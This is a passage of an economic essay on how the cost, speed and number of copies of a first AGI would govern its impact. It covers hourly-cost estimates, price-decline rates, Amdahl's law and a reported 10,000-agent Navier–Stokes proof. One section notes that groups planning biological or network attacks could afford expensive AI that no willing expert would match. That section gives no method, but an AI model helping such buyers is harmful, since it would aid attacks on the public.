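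More inference compute doesn't improve results on every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. The gains were largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The test method may also have increased the gains. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind these results, models could submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt, far more than a client would review in ordinary work such as accounting.

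### Ord's estimates of the hourly cost

In December 2025 Ord tried to estimate whether AI agents were becoming more expensive relative to people. He used a chart from METR's GPT-5 results that shows the time horizon each model reaches as spending on a task increases. The chart also has a curve for human software engineers, whose cost rises roughly in proportion to task length, at $120 an hour or more.

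On each curve, the length of task the model can complete at first grows faster than spending, then more slowly, and finally hardly at all. Ord looked for two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the cost divided by the time horizon is lowest. The "saturation point" is where spending 10 percent more lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent. METR's headline figures are closer to the saturation point.

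| Model | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

So the same model can cost far less than an engineer on short tasks and as much as one on tasks near its limit. Counting failures raises the cost of AI further, since at a 50 percent success rate o3's $350 per hour becomes $700 per hour of completed work.

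Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical uses would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord listed several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covered few models. Some gave no answer until the last moment, which distorted the ends of their curves. METR appeared to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from the prices of an older model, o1, so the true costs might be several times lower. The definition of saturation was partly arbitrary, and he had not fitted a trend or plotted hourly cost against release date.

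The most serious gap is the missing plot of cost against release date. A correlation between horizon and cost among models sold at about the same time doesn't show that costs rise over time. Grok 4 came out after o3 and was far cheaper at both points, though the doubts about OpenAI's prices affect that comparison too.

AISI's data also suggest a slower rise in token use with task length. For each of 289 tasks, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model and found that the number of tokens grew with the time a human needs, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At a power of 1.0, long and short tasks need the same number of tokens per hour of human time. At 0.7, a 40-hour task needs only about a third as many tokens per hour as a one-hour task. But counting only the cheapest successes leaves out failed runs and less efficient models, which a customer also has to pay for. AISI's own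 round figures also rise faster, from millions of tokens for an hour-long task to billions for a week-long one.

### Cheap on routine work, expensive at the limit

The evidence on whether AI costs more than the people it matches varies greatly with how hard the work is. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents using two models cost $0.94 and $2.39. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88 percent less time. OpenAI's GDPval study likewise found GPT-5 hundreds of times cheaper than experts, before counting the cost of reviewing its work. In both studies the AI's work was often not good enough, so these figures are not the cost of human-level work.

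The last small gains in performance can be very expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research and development tasks in June and July 2026, scoring each model by the best of three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 0.790, averaging $89.90 per run, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Opus scored 2 percent higher and cost more than five times as much. An employer would usually choose GPT-5.5, but a laboratory trying to be first to a milestone would choose Opus.

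The closest real case to Costly is GPT-6 Astra, which matched human players on the ARC-AGI-3 games at about 27 times what they were paid. It is less clear whether models cost more than people on longer work. One AISI exercise, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, needed at least 30 million tokens. At $20 per million, that is at least $600, compared with $1,000 for a professional paid $50 an hour. A model rebuilding an existing program for Epoch AI used up to 1 billion tokens, or $20,000 at the same price, on work that would take an engineer weeks. At that cost, the model would be cheaper only if an engineer paid $50 an hour needed more than ten weeks.

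So the fourth step of Ord's argument is plausible for work at the edge of what AI can do, but much less plausible for routine work, where models were already cheap before they could do the work well.

### From $5,000 an hour to $50

The main reply to Ord is that a high price may not last. Epoch AI's latest estimate, in Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a version of o3 could score 75 percent on a set of difficult science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

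The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate an initial rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors catch up. This matters for Ord's argument because the first human-level system would be at the start of this decline.

If the price falls by a factor of f each year, the number of years Costly needs to go from $5,000 to $50 an hour is

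log(5,000 / 50) / log f.

| Yearly fall in price | Time to reach $50 | Time to reach $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 3 years |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

If the yearly price decline instead slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, Costly's price would reach $50 in about 16 months. It would take ten years if the price fell only 1.6-fold a year.

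Other estimates vary widely. An earlier one by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on a harder one. At the 3.23-fold rate, Costly would need almost four years.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means they roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

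Part of the disagreement probably comes from which models' prices are counted. Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that reached a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers a broad range of models on sale. An employer who wants to replace a $50 worker and needs only that worker's level of ability has good reason to choose the cheapest option, which favours the faster rate. But a cheap model that matches an expensive one on science questions may not match it at running an audit. Benchmark scores are even less reliable when the questions have leaked into training data. When Zhu excluded benchmarks flagged for such leaks, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate moved by 0.49 log points, a large shift for an estimate of 0.73.

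Developers can also use an expensive system to make a cheap one, by running it to produce good answers and then training another model to give those answers directly. Ord acknowledges this possibility and says it could shorten the time to AGI. If a developer spends $500 million on such answers and sells 100 million hours of the new model's work, the answers add $5 to the cost of each hour, however much an hour of the original system cost.

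Falling token prices don't reduce the cost of checking the AI's work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a task is ready for automation only if a machine can do it cheaply and a person can afford to verify the result. If a $50-an-hour professional has to spend 15 minutes checking each hour of AI work, the checking costs $12.50. That adds little to Costly's price of $5,000, but once the price has fallen to $5, checking makes up most of the $17.50 total. Some results, such as the outcome of an investment, take years to judge, and verifying them may remain prohibitively expensive even if the AI is free.

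### Who would pay $5,000 an hour

Another reply is that some work is worth almost any price. A system that costs more than a human worker can still matter if a few hundred hours of its work can cause great harm or save many lives.

Costly only matches a professional who charges $50, so the buyers who matter are those who can't hire one. A group planning a biological attack may find no expert willing to help, or may fear that an expert would report it. Ord points out that people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about weapons, can accept inference costs that would ruin a business. The 20-hour network attack would cost $100,000 with Costly, which many criminal groups could afford.

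Some uses of the same kind are good. In an epidemic, a country might need a thousand more epidemiologists within a month but be unable to train them in time. A month of their work is about 160,000 hours, which Costly would supply for $800 million. That would be too much to pay for staffing a health service in normal times, but it would be reasonable if it shortened the epidemic by even a few days.

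Ord also mentions demonstrations for policymakers and safety research. If the price falls tenfold a year, the public would have about two years between the first expensive system and one that competes with ordinary professionals. A definition of AGI that ignores cost is useful for this purpose because it gives the earlier date. An employment forecast based on the same definition should add those two years, or more than four if prices fall only threefold a year.

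### Wages and adoption after AGI

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. He calls work "bottleneck" if growth can't continue without it and "supplementary" otherwise. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some supplementary work. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

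In the model, every kind of work takes a finite amount of computing, and the supply of computing keeps growing until it is worth using for all bottleneck work. AGI need not be cheap when it arrives. The long-run wage is r × p, the amount of computing that replaces an hour of work multiplied by the price of that computing. While Costly is the only AGI, that figure is $5,000, which puts no pressure on a $50 wage. Once the same work takes $5 of computing, the wage has to fall towards $5 for the professional to stay competitive. Workers are therefore better off for as long as AGI is inefficient. The price p is what the computing could earn in its best other use, so heavy demand for chips elsewhere would also keep wages up.

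Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for expecting little to happen at the milestone. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects, because a general-purpose technology affects the economy only after companies have built products around it and changed how they work. That takes as long as people and institutions need to adapt. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences.

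Their argument doesn't require AGI to be expensive. Even if a hospital could use Abundant for $5 an hour, it would still have to decide who is liable for mistakes, connect Abundant to patient records and retrain its staff. Recent data from inside AI companies give the argument some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's own measurements of how long a research task its models could handle with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times the measured ones. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks, which a lower price would not fix.

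The delay Ord describes ends when the price of AI falls below the wage, but the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe could continue for decades afterwards. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Costly's two to four years of high prices would make little difference to when most accountants lose work to AI. Those years would matter much more for an attack or an emergency, because one determined buyer can use the system without waiting for an industry to reorganise.

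## What follows when speed and number of copies are left open

Even if the first AGI cost only $5 an hour from the start, its effects would depend on how many copies its owner could run and how fast each one worked. Scarce, which can replace a hundred professionals at a time, and Abundant, which can replace 20 million, both count as AGI under most definitions. Several researchers have estimated how many copies the first AGI would have, and their estimates range from thousands to billions.

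### Estimating the first AGI population

The usual method is to divide a developer's computing power by the amount that one copy needs. Tom Davidson used it in 2023 to estimate how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, sets out the calculation:

1. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10^18 operations per second. After training, OpenAI can use the same chips to run the model.
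2. Producing one token takes about 10^12 operations, if GPT-4 has 500 billion weights and uses each of them in two operations.
3. The chips can therefore produce about 3 million tokens per second.
4. A person's thinking, speaking and writing come to about ten tokens per second, so the chips can run 300,000 copies at human speed.

The figure of ten tokens per second is mostly guesswork. People type only about 1.2 tokens per second, and at that rate the same chips could run 2.6 million copies. The calculation also assumes that one token from GPT-4 is worth as much as one token of human thought. If each answer takes 30 times as many tokens, as in Ord's example of a reasoning model, the original estimate falls to 10,000 copies. The count therefore varies by a factor of 260 with the same chips and model size.

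Davidson expected the number of copies a developer could run to grow with each generation of models. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, takes a hundred times as many operations to train but only ten times as many to produce a token. A developer with enough chips to train it in the same time as the previous model could run ten times as many copies. That would mean 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

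Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a larger workforce in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, with perhaps 100 million human-equivalents that would soon afterwards work at ten times human speed or more. He assumed that the cost of a token would stay roughly level as models improved, because GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. If so, a hundred times as much computing power runs a hundred times as many copies, rather than ten times as many. Starting from Davidson's 300,000, two such increases lead to 3 billion copies instead of 30 million. But the price per hour of work could still rise, since newer models often use many more tokens for the same task.

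*Counting AGIs* compares several assumptions for 2030, using Epoch AI's projections of the computing power available by then. These figures assume that a human-speed copy produces 13.3 tokens per second, except in the row about the brain.

| Assumption | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Operations per token grow in proportion to training | 7,800 |
| Each chip's output falls in proportion to the model's size | 20 million |
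| A copy needs as many operations as a human brain | 22 million |
| The cost of a token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

The highest estimate is nearly 800,000 times the lowest. The lowest is also the least plausible, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to run models, and the post treats the method behind it as the hardest to justify. The post concludes that the first AGI population will probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving estimates toward the upper end.

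### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates can draw on data about how people use AI, but they still have to convert tokens into workers. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models, which produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, amounted to 7 million digital workers. It based this estimate on two conversions. The first assumes that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI could match 80 million workers. The second is based on GPT-5, which used far more than 240,000 tokens for a day's worth of software work, and it lowers the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval ran from 400,000 to 300 million, and the estimate covered only tasks that the models could already do.

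*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives almost the same number, 6.8 million digital workers, for the whole world in early 2026. One of its methods divides the roughly $90 billion a year that AI providers earn by the cost of a digital worker. That method measures how much AI work customers pay for, which can be much less than the chips could do.

The most recent estimate, from Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is far higher. It covers the agents that could run at once on the chips manufacturers can build with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4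 Pro, a cheaper model.

Li and Bye count each continuously running session as one agent, regardless of how much it gets done. At any given time, 171 million sessions would do the work of 3.4 million professionals if they all ran at the speed of Slow, and of 3.4 billion if they all ran at the speed of Abundant. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to the amount of work unless their speed is also given. AI 2027 is unusual in forecasting both. It predicts that by the end of 2027, about a million copies will run at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 percent of a leading company's computing power. The benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* also covers both. It records how fast each request produces tokens and how many input and output tokens the hardware handles per second for all the agents together.

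Any such count also goes out of date quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which increased 2.6-fold.

### Why copies cannot replace speed

Multiplying copies by speed gives the total amount of work a fleet can do, but not how soon it can finish a particular job. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from using N copies instead of one:

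speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N).

Here p is the share of the job that copies can do at the same time, measured by how long it would take one copy. The remaining share, 1 − p, consists of steps that have to follow one another, so extra copies don't shorten it. If p is 95 percent and N is 10,000, the speed-up is

1 / (0.05 + 0.000095) ≈ 20.

If 5 percent of a job can't be divided among copies and the rest can be divided evenly, a hundred copies finish it about 17 times as fast as one copy. Even a million copies would be less than 20 times as fast, because that 5 percent takes as long as before.

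The table applies this to a job that would take a professional 2,000 hours (about a year), where 95 percent of the work can be split up.

| Worker | Copies used | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| One professional | — | 2,000 hours |
| Costly | 10,000 | 100 hours |
| Slow | 1,000,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Scarce | 100 | 119 hours |
| Abundant | 1,000,000 | 5 hours |

Slow's fleet can do as much work as 20,000 professionals, but it takes two and a half times as long as one professional working alone to finish the task, because some steps must be done in sequence. Those steps would take a person 100 hours and take Slow 5,000.

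Delays of the kind Amodei expects in biology add the same number of hours for every fleet. If this job included 500 hours of waiting for an experiment and a regulator, the professional would need 2,500 hours, Scarce 619 and Abundant 505. Abundant has 200,000 times Scarce's capacity but would finish only 18 percent sooner. Its main advantage is that it can do thousands of such projects at once.

Research is also harder to scale up than manufacturing, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling a factory's inputs can at least double its output, because two identical products are worth twice as much as one. But two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

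Copies of one model may be especially likely to duplicate each other's work, since they tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and notes without years of training, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit on that number.

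The value of p can therefore rise as developers build better tools for coordinating agents, though nobody knows how far. Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat others' work.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a team of AI agents to work on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, though researchers at New York University and Anthropic allege that OpenAI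 took advantage of leaked research details.

The total is at most

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours,

or about 100 years for one agent working without a break. It would be lower if some agents started late or sat idle.

The agents worked for a combined century, but any chain of reasoning in which each step depended on the last had to fit into 88 hours. The other agent-hours may have gone into failed approaches, duplicated work, checks, or separate parts of the proof. A single agent that happened to start with the right approach might have finished in much less than a century.

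Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the search was followed by 17 hours of formal verification, in which software checks every step of a proof. If more agents had reduced the search to almost nothing but left the verification unchanged, the total would have fallen from 105 hours to 17, a speed-up of about six times. The maximum speed-up could be higher, because agents can share some of the verification too.

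The test systems would take very different amounts of time and money to do the same job. Suppose that all four were as good at mathematics as OpenAI's agents, that those agents worked at human speed, and that the search could be split into at most 10,000 equal parts. Costly would take 88 hours and cost $4.4 billion. The other three would each cost $4.4 million, but Abundant would finish in under four and a half hours, Slow in six months and Scarce in a year.

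### One copy, a team or a company

The proof also leaves open whether a definition of AGI should assess the model, the team of 10,000 agents, or OpenAI as a whole. Even assessing the model requires knowing which model did the work. According to the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. If so, citing the discovery of the proof as a reason to call Astra AGI gives it credit for the internal model's work.

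A single proof could not satisfy any of the main definitions, because they all require a wide range of abilities. But the definitions differ on what would get credit for this proof.

| Definition | What would get the credit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably the team, since the wording refers to "systems" |
| Google DeepMind's 2026 framework | The team, if testers evaluate it as a whole system |
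| Metaculus general question | The team, if its agents form a "unified" system |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Whatever chooses the actions, which could be a team or a company |
| Bostrom's collective superintelligence | The team or the company |
| Amodei's powerful AI | The model together with the cluster that runs it |

One way to decide whether the ability belongs to the model or the team is to consider whether a single copy would have found the proof if it had run for a hundred years. If so, the team added only speed, and the ability belongs to the model. But a lone copy might lose track of its work or keep repeating a mistake that another agent would have caught, in which case the ability would belong to the team, including the software that coordinates it. A hundred-year test is impractical, but testers could give one copy and a team the same total number of agent-hours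 on smaller problems and compare the results.

The choice of unit also changes the number of AGIs. If the unit is a single copy, Abundant has a million AGIs and Scarce has a hundred. If the unit is a team of 10,000 copies, Abundant has 100 AGIs and Scarce has too few copies for one.

A definition of AGI works poorly when applied to a whole company, because a company also includes people. OpenAI's staff built the system and chose the problem, and a company with enough skilled employees can already do most kinds of cognitive work without any AI. Companies matter more for predicting AI's effects, since they decide how many copies to run and what to use them for.

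### What to expect after the milestone

A system announced as AGI could do the work of 100 people or of 100 million, so the announcement alone can't support a prediction of sudden change. The number of copies would matter most if AI stayed near human level for several years, perhaps because a war interrupted chip production or governments halted development. *Counting AGIs* calls such a period an "AI coldsnap". During one, a hundred million copies as productive as American workers would come close to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. If copies were scarce, they would make no visible difference to the size of the workforce.

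Many predictions of rapid progress depend on AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 10,000 people work at the leading AI companies. Scarce's hundred copies, running around the clock, would work as many hours as 420 full-time employees, which would add about 4 percent to that workforce. Abundant could supply the equivalent of 84 million employees.

More researchers don't speed up progress in proportion, because they also need computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the problem with a formula from economics. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

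pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both relative to today. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. Forethought's example uses ρ = −0.2 and keeps K fixed. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up progress only about 30-fold.

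In this model, Scarce would make AI research about 2 percent faster, and Abundant would make it about 15 times faster. These figures depend heavily on ρ, which is uncertain, and assume that Abundant's copies don't take chips away from experiments. Both systems count as AGI under most definitions, but only Abundant would speed up research anywhere near as much as people often expect AGI to.

Trammell adds that even a huge research workforce doesn't guarantee an explosion. Standard growth models assume that adding researchers can speed up progress, however many are already at work. Their predictions hold if methods for coordinating researchers improve as fast as the workforce grows. If coordination improves more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or growth may settle at a higher but steady rate.

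### Whether a developer could have only a hundred copies

Scarce may seem contrived, because a developer with enough chips to train AGI can usually run many copies of it. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, while producing a token takes about two. In the time it took to train the model, the same chips could produce three times as many tokens as it was trained on. On Davidson's assumptions, GPT-4 was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and its training chips could produce 30 trillion in 115 days.

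For those chips to run only a hundred copies, each copy would have to use 3,000 times as many tokens as Davidson assumed. Supplying 3 × 10^18 operations per second takes at least 3,000 H100s, which cost $6,000 an hour, or $60 an hour per copy. A system that is scarce because it needs so much ordinary computing power is therefore likely to be expensive too.

A developer that ran short of chips could also try to rent more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. So the reply holds for most systems that run on ordinary chips, but not when the limit comes from a special component or a licence. Scarce costs only $5 an hour to run, so its limit must come from one of these.

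For ordinary work, customers would bid the price of Scarce well above $5 an hour, to about $50, where hiring a professional becomes just as attractive. The owner would then make about $39 million a year from the hundred copies. Buyers who couldn't find a professional, such as a government in an epidemic, might offer far more. If they offered $5,000 an hour for each of the hundred copies, an accounting firm would find Scarce no more affordable than Costly.

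A definition with a cost condition therefore has to specify whether it means the cost of running a system or the price customers pay. The Forecasting Research Institute's cap of five times the cost of human labour applies to running costs, so Scarce would meet it even if it sold for a hundred times a professional's wage.

How long the high price lasted would depend on what caused the shortage. If a special component were scarce, the profits would give manufacturers a strong reason to make more of it. Even if the number of copies then grew 4.6-fold a year, it would take about six years to go from a hundred to a million. If a licence limited the number of copies, it could stay at a hundred indefinitely, however cheap each copy was to run.
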